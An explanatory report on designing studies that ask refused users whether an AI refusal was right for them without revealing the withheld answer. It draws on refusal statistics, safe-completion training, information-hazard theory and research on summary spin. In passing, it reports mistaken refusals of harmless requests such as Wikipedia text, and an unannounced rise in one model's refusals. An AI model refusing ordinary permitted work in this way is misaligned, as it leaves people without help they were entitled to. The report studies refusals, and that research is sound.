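# Testing whether refused users endorse an AI refusal without showing them the withheld answer

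## What a study of refused users tries to measure

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to turn down some requests, mostly those whose answers could help people hurt themselves or others. A refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines all or part of what the user asked for. Researchers usually judge refusals by checking whether the reply followed the developer's content policy or whether the model turned down something harmless. They can also ask the user, some time later, whether the refusal was right for them.

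A refused user has to judge the refusal without having seen the answer. Showing them the answer would reveal what the refusal withheld, so a study has to use something less than the full answer. How far anyone can trust the resulting verdicts depends on what the study wants the users to judge.

### The forms a refusal takes

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter that stops text before it reaches the user. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, and they define a refusal as any case where a model abstains from answering some or all of a query. Developers' rules also cover partial refusals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, requires models to follow instructions except in categories that require "refusal or safe completion".

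Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models to see what refusals look like in practice, and sorted the 3,200 replies. In 77% of cases the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. It complied fully in 17% and partly in 4%. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request, so the user would have got no message from the model.

About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical or legal reason, such as the harm the requested act would do, while 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the company's rules and 1% the model's own inability. The reasons differed sharply between models. GPT-4o, one of the older models, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. Across all refusals, 55% offered help with something else, and 39% supplied safer material in the same reply.

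These figures describe prompts that the researchers picked for being harmful. Dai and colleagues instead mostly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and found refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9%. Since anyone can read Wikipedia, many of those look like mistaken refusals, where the answer was harmless. People who have met a refusal therefore include some who asked for something dangerous and some who asked for an encyclopedia article.

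### Safe completions

*ALTSTEER* (2026), a proposal for making refusals more constructive, reports that a growing body of research has moved from bare refusals towards replies with explanations and safer alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version. It observes that older training taught models to sort prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which works badly for "dual-use" requests, where a general answer is harmless but a detailed one could help somebody do damage. OpenAI's method mainly rewards the model for giving a safe reply, rather than for judging the apparent intent behind the prompt.

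Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion (general guidance without operational detail) and a refusal that gives a brief reason and points to alternatives. In the second, automated graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09, and a curt refusal with helpfulness 0.1 and safety 1 gets 0.1. A careful overview with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1 gets 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

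Such an overview is a case of partial compliance: a reply that gives general information and leaves out the details a person could act on. (Li and colleagues use the same term for something slightly different, a reply that completes a recognizable part of the requested task. Their 4% therefore probably misses some replies of the kind OpenAI has in mind, which would fall among the 39% of refusals that supplied safer material.)

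OpenAI used safe-completion training in GPT-5. To test the method, Yuan and colleagues also had outside reviewers compare pairs of replies to 2,000 real prompts. When the two models differed only in their safety training, reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The rest were ties. Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

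This is decent evidence that people prefer the newer style of reply. It is much weaker evidence about whether refusals serve the users who get them, because the reviewers were reading other people's prompts and had no stake in the answers. The paper's automated grading also cannot register a user who was glad to be refused outright, because its four-point helpfulness scale uses a hard refusal as the standard example of a reply that "provides no value".

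### Two invented cases

Two examples make the rest easier to follow. Both are invented.

Ruth asks an AI system for a day-by-day plan for an extreme fast, which she means to do at home without medical supervision. The system declines, mentions the danger to her health and suggests that she talk to a doctor.

Owen asks how to secretly track his partner's phone. The system declines, saying the tracking would violate the partner's privacy. The risk here falls on someone outside the conversation.

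### Endorsement

Endorsement is the user's later judgement that the refusal was right for them. It's easy to measure something else by accident.

Satisfaction is how the user felt about the reply when it arrived. Ruth may have found the message preachy and still be grateful for it a month later. User experiments on refusal styles mostly measure this kind of immediate reaction. In the experiments that Li and colleagues review, people rated brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. A developer could respond by softening the wording of every refusal, which could raise satisfaction without changing anyone's view of whether the AI should have refused.

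Agreeing with the policy in general is also different from endorsing a particular refusal. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave, and reported that they largely agreed with the Model Spec. Ruth could have been one of them. She could believe that AI systems shouldn't write dangerous diet plans for strangers and still think she was a reasonable exception because she had fasted before.

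Ruth's health afterwards doesn't show whether she endorses the refusal, either. If she gives up on the fast and stays well, she may still resent having had the choice taken from her. If she instead follows a bad plan from a website and falls ill, she might blame the refusal because she thinks the AI system would have written her a safer plan, or she might decide that the refusal was the only sensible advice she got.

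Developers also predict what users would want on reflection, but a prediction is no substitute for asking. In the training method of Yuan and colleagues, an automated grader scores how well a reply supports the user's "underlying well-being and goals" as part of the helpfulness score. OpenAI addressed the general problem in its October 29, 2026 revision of the Model Spec, which is explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A passage quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, but not to treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, a developer who is confident that Ruth would thank it later still doesn't have Ruth's endorsement.

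The word "later" in the definition doesn't specify how long a study should wait before asking. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* retells an example from the new Model Spec in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate dessert. ChatGPT should check first and place the order if the user confirms the exception. The user wants different things before and during the craving, and neither preference is obviously the real one. A study of refusals has the same problem when deciding when to ask Ruth. After an hour she is still set on the fast, and after three months she may have forgotten what she wanted the plan for. There is probably no correct delay, so a study has to pick one and report it.

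Owen's case shows why the words "for them" matter. He might say that the refusal was right but no use to him. He might also come to think that it kept him from wrecking his relationship, which would be full endorsement. A questionnaire whose only question is "Was the refusal right?" will not distinguish these views. And because the refusal protected his partner, Owen's failure to endorse it would not show that it was a mistake. Ruth's informed disagreement would be much stronger evidence of a mistake, because nobody else's safety is at stake in her case.

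### The share a study is after

A study of refused users tries to measure the share who would call the refusal right for them if they knew what the system had withheld. The withheld answer is the one the user would have received without the refusal. Full disclosure means showing the user that complete answer before asking whether the refusal was right for them. A substitute is whatever a study uses in place of full disclosure, such as a summary of the answer, a redacted preview (with the hazardous parts blacked out or deleted), a matched vignette (a described case that resembles the request but whose answer is safe to show), or a proxy reader (a person or AI model who reads the answer and judges on the user's behalf).

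The substitution error is the endorsement rate measured with a substitute minus the rate that full disclosure would have given. Suppose 60 of 100 refused users would endorse the refusal after reading the withheld answer, but a study shows them summaries instead. After reading the summaries, 20 people endorse the refusal who would have rejected it had they read the answer, and 5 who would have endorsed it do not. The measured rate is 60 + 20 − 5 = 75%, so the substitution error is 15 percentage points.

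The error in the overall rate is the difference in size between two groups of misled users. If the summaries had swayed 20 users in each direction, the study would have reported the correct figure of 60% while misclassifying 40 of its 100 participants. Those mistakes may not matter for estimating an overall rate, but they matter a great deal for finding out which refusals users would object to.

A study faces two complications before it can consider substitutes. First, a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which is why Yuan and colleagues generated four replies to each prompt in their automated tests and graded them separately. There is therefore rarely one withheld answer, and a study has to choose one or sample several. Second, the group of refused users can change without warning. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related text increased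 substantially in August 2025, with no announcement from OpenAI. An endorsement rate therefore applies only to a particular model in a particular period.

### Judging an answer one has to imagine

Suppose a researcher skips all of this and just asks Ruth two weeks later whether the refusal was right for her, and she says yes.

A user who endorses the refusal may be imagining a reckless plan that would have put her in hospital. If the system would have written a cautious plan that often advised her to stop, she has endorsed withholding an answer it would not have given, and reading the real one might change her mind. A user who objects to the refusal could make the opposite mistake by imagining a plan that a good doctor might have drawn up for her personally, when the real one was a page of generic advice with an error in it.

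Users who haven't seen the withheld answer can only judge the one they imagine. Two users who disagree about a refusal might therefore agree completely if they read the same text, and two who both endorse it might be approving of different things. A larger sample does not solve this, because it only gives a more precise average of judgements about imagined answers.

The errors may not even cancel out, because the form of the refusal affects what the user imagines. When a model says it is declining because the request is dangerous, as most of the refusals in Li and colleagues' sample did in some way, it prompts the user to picture a dangerous answer. A bare refusal leaves the user to guess. Partial compliance shows the harmless portion of the answer, which may suggest that the rest was similar. These forms of refusal would probably produce different endorsement rates even if the withheld answers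 were identical. Li and colleagues studied only the models' outputs, not how users perceive them, so this remains a conjecture.

### Four properties of the withheld answer

What would Ruth need to know about the answer to judge the refusal properly? Four of its properties could plausibly change her mind.

A study of refused users first tries to measure how specific the withheld answer was, because losing an outline is different from losing a day-by-day schedule. Specificity is also central to how OpenAI's policy judges harm. Yuan and colleagues explain that the test for illicit requests is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so the policy rules out highly actionable guidance but usually allows general information. Specificity therefore tends to make an answer both more useful and more dangerous.

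The study also tries to measure how new the answer was to the user. If Ruth had already read everything in it, the refusal did her very little harm and gave her little protection. Newness depends on the reader as well as the text, so nobody can determine it from the answer alone. An expert may find a page elementary even though it would have told Ruth a dozen things she didn't know.

Whether the withheld answer was correct also matters. The 2025 Model Spec gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of a mistake an AI system can make even when it has understood the task. An error in the fasting plan would make it more dangerous to Ruth and give her a better reason to be glad of the refusal, but an error in the tracking instructions might well protect Owen's partner, because the tracking would fail.

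The last property is how dangerous the answer was, and to whom. Yuan and colleagues grade harm on a four-level scale that combines how bad the result could be with how likely it is. Ruth would want to know both, since a remote chance of serious injury and a near-certainty of feeling faint call for different decisions. In Owen's case the danger is to someone else, and he may give it less weight than his partner would.

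Even seeing the full plan would not let Ruth judge all four. She could easily see how specific it was, and only she could say how much of it was new to her. But unless she has medical training, she might not know whether it was correct or how badly it might have hurt her.

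## Why showing the withheld answer defeats the refusal

Showing Ruth the plan would undo the refusal that the researchers are asking about. Full disclosure is an obvious design to consider because she would learn far more about the plan by reading it than she can guess now.

### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". For example, if a chemist offers to sell a factory owner a cheaper way of making glue, the owner will want to see the method before he pays, but once he has seen it he can use it for free.

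Ruth is in the same position as the owner. She can't tell what she lost or avoided because of the refusal until she reads the plan, and once she reads it, the refusal no longer protects her.

Arrow also suggested that buyers who can't see information before deciding whether to buy it might go by the average value of similar information in the past. He expected this to lead to poor decisions whenever the same item is worth different amounts to different people. Refused users who judge an imagined answer are probably doing something similar. Ruth bases her guess about the fasting plan partly on other answers that AI systems have given her, which are a poor guide to how much of this one would be new to her.

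Arrow notes that the paradox disappears if the seller can keep property rights in the use of the information, but this remedy doesn't work for withheld answers. With a patent on the glue, the chemist can show the method to anyone, because a factory that uses it without paying will owe her compensation, and money is all she stands to lose. If Owen signs a promise not to use the tracking instructions and then breaks it, no payment undoes the harm to his partner, who never agreed to the arrangement and may never find out about it. Ruth could still end up in hospital even if she signed away every claim against the researchers.

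The two situations also differ in who gains from a leak. Arrow argues that it is efficient to make existing knowledge free to everyone, because passing it on costs very little. A leak of the chemist's method would hurt her but help other people, and she wants the factory to have the method if it pays her. The developer doesn't want Owen to have the tracking instructions at all, because their spread is itself the harm.

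A few refusals do fit the economic model. An AI system that declines to reproduce a song's lyrics protects a publisher's income, and researchers who want to show people the lyrics can buy a licence.

### How reading the answer can do harm

Whether researchers can show an answer depends on how showing it might hurt someone. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by the form in which the information travels, such as detailed data or a general idea, and by their effects, such as strengthening an enemy or upsetting the reader. His paper does not address policy, so the verdicts in the last column below are this report's own, based on his categories.

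| How showing the answer does harm | Nearest kinds of information hazard | Example | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses it against others | Enemy, data, idea and attention hazards | Instructions for tracking a partner's phone | Excluded |
| It exposes another person's private life | Embarrassment hazard | A stranger's medical history | Excluded unless that person agrees |
| The reader uses it against themselves | Temptation, ideological and role model hazards | A plan for an extreme fast | Restricted to users no longer at risk; excluded for suicide methods |
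| Reading it is distressing | Psychological reaction and evocation hazards | A graphic account of a relative's death | Allowed, with a warning |
| It does harm only for a time | Spoiler hazard | The ending of a film | Allowed once the time has passed |
| It costs an owner money | Intellectual property hazard | Song lyrics | Allowed, with a licence |

Showing the withheld answer most clearly defeats the refusal when people could use the answer against others. Owen may be trustworthy, but the researchers have no good way to tell, and the person who could be harmed if they misjudge him has not agreed to take part.

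Showing Owen the tracking instructions can do harm even if they are easy to find online. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from, so pointing out an effective one saves them a long search. Concealment can have the same effect, because people may infer that whatever someone is trying to hide must be valuable. Even inviting Owen to a study is therefore slightly risky, because telling him that the system had a dangerous answer to his question gives him a reason to look for it.

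The case for disclosure is stronger when only the reader is at risk, since adults can agree to take risks with their own health. Bostrom describes two ways true information can harm the person who receives it. It can tempt them, as a vivid description of a fine wine might tempt a recovering alcoholic. It can also be dangerous when combined with a false belief. In his example, a man who does whatever his scripture commands learns, correctly, that it commands him to drink sea water. Ruth might likewise read an accurate account of how people get through a ten-day fast and try one because she mistakenly believes she is healthy enough.

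Researchers could therefore show the plan only to users who have given up on fasting and been cleared by a doctor, but this would bias the results. Suppose half of the refused users have lost interest in fasting and half are still determined to fast. If, after reading the plan, 80% of those who lost interest would endorse the refusal and 40% of those still determined would, the true rate is 60%. A study that excluded the determined users for their safety would report 80%.

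Even this restriction isn't enough for suicide methods. Bostrom cites several studies that link media reports of high-profile suicides to copycat deaths, and a researcher can't be sure that a participant's crisis is over.

The problem is easier to handle when the refusal is meant to spare the user distress. Suppose a man asks exactly what happened to his brother's body in a car crash, and the system declines out of concern for him. The answer could hurt only him, and he can stop reading. Some of the paradox remains, because he can't know how upsetting the account is until he reads it, but the researchers can warn him in general terms and begin with the mildest part.

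Three complications apply to every row of the table. Bostrom deliberately covers only true information, but a withheld answer may contain dangerous mistakes, so a competent person has to check it before participants see it. Answers also fall under several headings. Ruth could forward her plan to a teenage cousin, for example, and then the stricter rule has to apply. Finally, the answers that researchers can show freely mostly come from refusals with less at stake.

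### Leaks, incentives and missing texts

Every participant who sees the answer could leak it. Arrow points out that a single buyer can destroy a seller's monopoly on information, because copying it costs next to nothing. A participant can copy the answer just as easily by photographing the screen. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of passing on what they read, a study of 200 people has an 87% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With 20 people the chance falls to 18%, but the margin of error on the endorsement rate grows from about ±7 percentage points to about ±22.

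Such studies would also give people a reason to make refused requests. If researchers reveal the answer to one refused request in every 100, chosen at random, someone who sends 100 such requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Limiting each account to one entry would help, although new accounts are easy to open. People who join to get an answer would also distort the results, because they would give whatever verdict gets them to it. The researchers could try to keep the study secret, but that would work only until participants described it online.

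Often there is no answer to show, because a model that declines a request usually never writes one. The exception is when a safety filter blocks a reply that the model has already written. Otherwise, the researchers would have to get an answer from a version of the same model without its safety training, from another company's model that complies with the request, or from an expert they pay to write one.

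The version without safety training may not show what Ruth would otherwise have received, even though it seems like the closest match. If her system was trained to give safe completions, it might have sent her a cautious overview of fasting rather than a day-by-day plan. The overview would be safe to show her, and she might well be annoyed that she never got it, while the plan might make her grateful for the refusal. Her verdict could therefore depend on which alternative the researchers chose. No observation can settle what the system would have written, so they have to state their choice and defend it.

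Writing the answer creates a risk of its own. Bostrom gives the example of military research, where a country that invents a weapon also creates information its enemies can steal. Researchers who commission 200 dangerous answers likewise create a file that someone has to guard. Most substitutes share this problem, because somebody has to write the full answer before anyone can summarise it or black out parts of it.

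### Why the usual debriefing is impossible

Research-ethics rules generally expect people to know what they are agreeing to when they join a study. Ethics committees can make an exception for incomplete disclosure, where researchers hold back some information because the study would not work if participants had it. Committees usually want the risk to be small and want the researchers to explain afterwards, in a debriefing, what they held back and why.

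In most experiments, the debriefing reveals nothing that needs to stay hidden. Researchers who said they were testing memory when they were testing conformity can admit this at the end. But in a study of refused users that relies on a substitute, the researchers are hiding the withheld answer itself, so a complete debriefing would reveal it.

The researchers can instead give most of the explanation at the start. Before Ruth agrees to take part, they can tell her that she will never see the full plan, how they made the summary she'll read in its place, who checked the summary, and why they are withholding the rest. Afterwards they can explain what the study was for and let her withdraw her replies. This approach leaves out part of the plan without misleading her about the omission. Deliberate deception would be much harder to defend. If researchers gave Ruth a distorted summary to find out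 how easily summaries sway people, they could admit the distortion later but couldn't fully prove to her what the real plan contained.

Debriefing doesn't make full disclosure safe, either. It is meant to correct false beliefs, and Clifford and Sullivan (2023) note in *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* that conventional debriefing is not always completely effective even at that. If Owen sees accurate instructions for tracking a phone, he has no false belief to correct, and debriefing can't make him forget what he learned.

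### Verdicts that the reading itself distorts

Even if researchers could show every user the withheld answer without hurting anyone, the users' verdicts would still not settle whether the refusals were right.

One reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. The danger of the longer fast will look obvious to Ruth if she has fainted during a milder one since the refusal, but exaggerated if a friend has completed a long fast without trouble. The system had the same grounds for refusing in either case.

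Reading the plan can also distort her memory, because facts she has just learned may feel like things she already knew. This makes it seriously difficult to measure how much of the answer was new to her. The researchers can reduce the problem by asking her, before she reads the plan, to write down what she knows about fasting and how dangerous she expects the plan to be, but they can't remove the effect of whatever has happened to her since the refusal.

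The text may also change what its readers believe. Clifford and Sullivan found that survey questions alone can do this when they tested whether asking people about conspiracy theories helps to spread them. They recruited 1,303 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and surveyed the main group up to four times over about a week. The final survey asked each person about 12 conspiracy theories, such as the claim that someone is withholding a cure for cancer. People in the main group had already answered questions about four of these in all three earlier surveys and about another four only in the first. The remaining four were new to them.

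Some people only had to agree or disagree with each conspiracy theory. Answering once about a theory made them 3.2 percentage points more likely to endorse it a week later, and answering three times made them 3.5 points more likely. Without earlier exposure, people endorsed about 21% of the theories. Others had to choose between a conspiracy theory and a conventional explanation of the same event. Their belief in the conspiracy theories did not rise detectably, and they became more likely to pick the conventional explanation.

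The evidence is limited. When Clifford and Sullivan combined the two formats, a single exposure had no significant effect, and their earlier exploratory study found no effect. People may also react differently to instructions than to conspiracy theories. Still, a withheld answer is usually much longer than a survey question and is meant to be followed, so it could easily have a larger influence. A confidently written schedule for a ten-day fast may make such a fast seem normal, and Ruth might then object to the refusal because reading the plan changed her mind.

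The experiment also suggests how to word the endorsement question. "Do you agree that the refusal protected you?" gives users only one interpretation, which they may adopt. It would be better to ask whether the refusal mostly protected them or mostly kept something useful from them.

### Full-information accounts of a person's good

The idea behind full disclosure is that Ruth becomes a better judge of what is good for her when she knows more. Philosophers have debated a much more ambitious version of this idea.

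Full-information accounts hold that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew enough. They revise the simpler view that something is good for you if you want it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the standard kind of counterexample to the simpler view: a person may want a strong drug only because they don't know what it will do to them in the long run.

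Peter Railton proposed the best-known version in 1986. He held that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want, or to pursue, if they considered their actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Shemmer explains the phrase "want themselves to want" with the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser and asks what it would want for the labourer as he is.

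Researchers can apply this distinction. After Ruth has read the plan, they should ask whether, knowing what she knows now, she would have wanted the system to give it to the person she was when she asked for it. She may be glad to have read the plan, or may have no further use for it, but neither reaction shows whether she endorses the refusal.

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati (1995) also attacked it in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. One of their objections, as Shemmer summarises it, is that nobody could be fully informed. You would have to know what each life open to you feels like to the person living it, and then compare those lives. But some points of view exclude each other, so you could not occupy them all at once.

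*Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the writer gwern on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways an ideal judge might compare lives by living them. A "serial" judge lives them one after another and remembers each, so it knows too much to live the later ones as the real person would. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next, so its verdicts may contradict each other. Ruth faces a similar problem on a small scale when she reads the plan. She can no longer see the refusal the way someone who hasn't read the plan would, and a human reader can't forget a text on request.

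According to *Against utilitarianism*, the argument depends on the premise that the ideal judge must never make a mistake, and it fails without that premise. Murphy (1999) suggests that a theory might also escape the objection by requiring less information. Full disclosure requires very little, since Ruth only has to read one text rather than sample every life she might lead, so the charge of incoherence mostly doesn't apply to it.

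Asking for less information creates a problem, though, because people's judgements of what is good may keep changing as they learn more. Loeb (1995) raised this worry, among others, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. Ruth might reject the refusal after reading the plan, accept it when a doctor points out an error in the plan, and reject it again on learning that the website she turned to instead had even worse advice. Stopping after the plan is convenient for researchers, but her verdict at that point is not final.

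Rosati also asked why anyone should defer to their informed self. A person could accept that their informed self would want something for them and still dismiss it, reasoning that so much learning had made that self a different person. Shemmer reports that Rosati was unsure how strong this objection was. The informed self might keep its authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person seek a better-informed view.

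The objection seems weak for most withheld answers, since a few pages about fasting won't turn Ruth into a different person. It is much stronger when the text is meant to change its reader. Suppose a student asks an AI system to write the most persuasive recruiting speech it can for a violent movement, and the system declines. If researchers later show him the speech and it persuades him, he will say the refusal was wrong, but his verdict shouldn't count against the refusal.

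Shemmer discusses a similar case, in which a person's informed self converts to a religion. The information permits the conversion without requiring it, so the person who hasn't converted has no good reason to convert too. He concludes that an informed self's advice should count only if the actual person, or someone that person reasonably trusts, could in principle see why the advice is justified. Researchers could apply the same test by asking participants to explain their verdicts. Ruth can say that the plan listed warning signs she didn't know about, and that knowing them would have made her safer, whereas the student may be able to say only that the speech convinced him.

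### What "the right answer" can mean

"The right answer" about a refusal could mean whether it was in fact good for the user, or what the user would say about it after reading the withheld text. An argument by the philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, helps explain how these are related. Checking your watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and a fresh battery would add nothing. Giving Ruth information before asking for her verdict makes sense for the same reason. She could be wrong about facts such as how likely the plan was to injure her. Her informed verdict is therefore good but fallible evidence about the refusal.

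To assess a substitute for showing the answer, researchers need a standard they can observe in at least some cases. A workable one is the verdict the same user would give on the refusal after writing down what they already knew, reading one specified version of the answer, and waiting a stated time. Nobody can observe that verdict for the most dangerous answers, so any estimate has to come from other cases.

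The substitution error measures how far a substitute's result is from the full-disclosure rate, which is itself a flawed standard. A summary that matched this rate exactly would also reproduce the effects of hindsight and of any persuasion in the text, so one that missed it might be an improvement. Suppose 60% of users endorse a refusal after reading the withheld fasting plan, because many of them overlook a dangerous mistake in it. Of those who instead read a summary with a doctor's note about the mistake, 80% endorse the refusal. The substitution error is 20 percentage points, even though the people who read the summary knew the more important fact. Before researchers blame a substitute for a gap like this, they should find out what each group knew that the other didn't.

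## Describing the answer in a summary

The simplest way to avoid showing Ruth the fasting plan is to describe it to her. She reads a paragraph about what the plan contained, and the researchers then ask whether the refusal was right for her. However, her verdict now depends on what the writer chose to include and how they worded it.

### Making the summary

Researchers first need an answer to describe, and for most refusals they have to generate or commission one. They decide how much detail to include, write the summary, and check that it doesn't reveal anything dangerous. Then they show it to the user and ask whether they endorse the refusal.

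Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail. Here are three invented summaries of the same fasting plan:

- **Short:** "The answer was a plan for a long fast at home."
- **Medium:** "The answer was a two-page, day-by-day plan for a ten-day fast. It covered what to drink, how to cope with tiredness, when to stop and how to start eating again. One sentence at the end recommended seeing a doctor."
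- **Detailed:** the medium summary, followed by "A doctor who read the plan found most of its advice on ordinary health websites. The list of reasons to stop left out some of the most serious ones, and the advice on eating again contained a mistake that could cause a medical emergency. She expected most healthy adults who followed the plan to feel faint and a few to need hospital treatment."

None of these would help anyone fast, but they differ in how much they convey about the four properties that could change Ruth's mind.

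| Property of the plan | Short | Medium | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific it was | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| How new it was to Ruth | No | Partly, since she can compare the topics with what she knows | Somewhat better, since she learns that most of it was public |
| Whether it was correct | No | No | Yes, if she trusts the doctor |
| How dangerous it was, and to whom | No | Only by implication | Yes |

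The detailed summary contains a medical opinion that Ruth couldn't get from the plan itself. It is less helpful for judging how much of the plan would have been new to her, but the researchers could list the questions that the plan answered, such as "When should a person stop fasting?", and ask her which ones she could have answered herself.

More detail can also change Ruth's judgment of the refusal. She learns from the detailed summary that starting to eat again can be dangerous, which may be the most useful information in the exchange. She might then endorse the refusal because the researchers have given her what the AI system didn't. A summary this detailed is close to partial compliance, so the researchers should ask her to judge the reply she originally received.

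To check for leaks, the researchers can give the summary to someone with relevant skills who hasn't seen the answer and ask them to reconstruct the answer. They ask a second person to do the same with only the user's original request. If the person with the summary gets much closer, the summary reveals too much.

Ruth's detailed summary would probably pass this check, but an equally detailed one for Owen probably wouldn't. Describing the kind of tool involved would narrow his search, and an expert's assurance that the instructions work would encourage him to keep looking. He may therefore have to judge the refusal from something like the medium summary, without learning whether the instructions were correct.

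### When a summary is enough

Let A be the withheld answer, S(A) its summary, and E the verdict that a user would give after full disclosure, with E = 1 if they endorse the refusal and E = 0 if they don't. The summary suffices only if E depends on A through S(A) alone:

P(E = 1 | A) = P(E = 1 | S(A))

If you know the summary, knowing the rest of the answer doesn't help you predict whether the user would endorse the refusal. So any two answers that fit the same summary must have the same endorsement rate.

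The medium summary fails this condition. It fits both a careful plan that lists every serious reason to stop and a reckless plan that leaves most of them out. Suppose 30% of users would endorse the refusal after reading the careful plan and 90% after reading the reckless one. People who see only the summary can't tell the plans apart, so they endorse both refusals at the same rate, say 60%. The substitution error is +30 percentage points for the careful plan and −30 for the reckless one. If the AI system nearly always writes careful plans, the study will overstate the endorsement rate for its refusals by a factor of about two.

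How much detail the summary needs depends on the user. Someone who has come to believe that AI systems should never help people with fasting would endorse the refusal whatever the withheld plan contained, so even a short summary is enough for them.

The condition is hard to meet because the dangerous details that researchers leave out are often also what made the answer useful. Researchers can sometimes solve this by describing what a detail would do instead of giving it. Ruth only needs to know that the advice about starting to eat again was mistaken and what could have happened if she had followed it.

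A summary works less well for Owen. The instructions may have been useful because they contained a method he hadn't thought of, but he can't say whether he had thought of it until someone names it. A summary fails completely for the student who asked for a recruiting speech, because a speech's force is in its wording. Summaries therefore suit answers that matter for their consequences better than answers that matter for a single idea or a particular text.

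### How wording moves judgements of unseen content

Ruth may still react differently to a summary that meets the condition than she would to the plan. The summary's tone can mislead her even if every relevant fact is there.

The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where people often judge a study from a short description of it. Researchers call a description "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In the SPIIN trial, published in 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned cancer researchers to read abstracts (the summaries at the top of scientific papers) with or without spin. The abstracts described trials whose main results were not statistically significant.

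The systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports that readers of the slanted abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), even though they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. They were also 0.77 points more interested in reading the full paper. If a slanted summary has a similar effect on refused users, it could make them want the withheld answer more and therefore resent the refusal.

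Patients seem to be easier to sway. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, recruited 900 people from an online community for patients and caregivers. Each read one news story about a drug, either with its original spin or rewritten by the researchers to remove it. They then rated how likely the drug was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

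| Type of study in the news story | Mean rating with spin | Mean rating without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early human trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 |

These large differences come from more than tone. Besides deleting slanted language, the researchers added cautions, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for use in patients. The participants were a small, self-selected fraction of the roughly 81,000 people invited, and most were women over 50. Random assignment makes the comparison between versions trustworthy, but the effect could easily be larger or smaller among refused users.

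Boutron and colleagues give several possible reasons why the effect was smaller in SPIIN. One is that cancer researchers have more practice at interpreting studies. Another is that abstracts report a trial's design, size and results, so readers can judge by more than the tone. A summary of a withheld answer should therefore favour facts that readers can weigh. For example, "One sentence at the end recommended seeing a doctor" is better than "the plan paid little attention to safety".

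### Summaries written by AI models

In a study with hundreds of refusals, an AI model could write the summaries. This would save money and expose fewer people to dangerous text, but the model might change the meaning as it shortens the answer.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped numbers or other limits on who it applied to, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. In one example, the original text reported that two doses of a diabetes drug had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as a claim that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option".

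Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the researchers asked only for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of LLaMA's contained one. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the counts to 80 and 93. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI-written summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI-written ones. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles.

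Some of these changes, such as putting a result in the present tense, rarely mislead anyone much. Companies have since replaced all the models in the study. But the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, so the problem may not have gone away.

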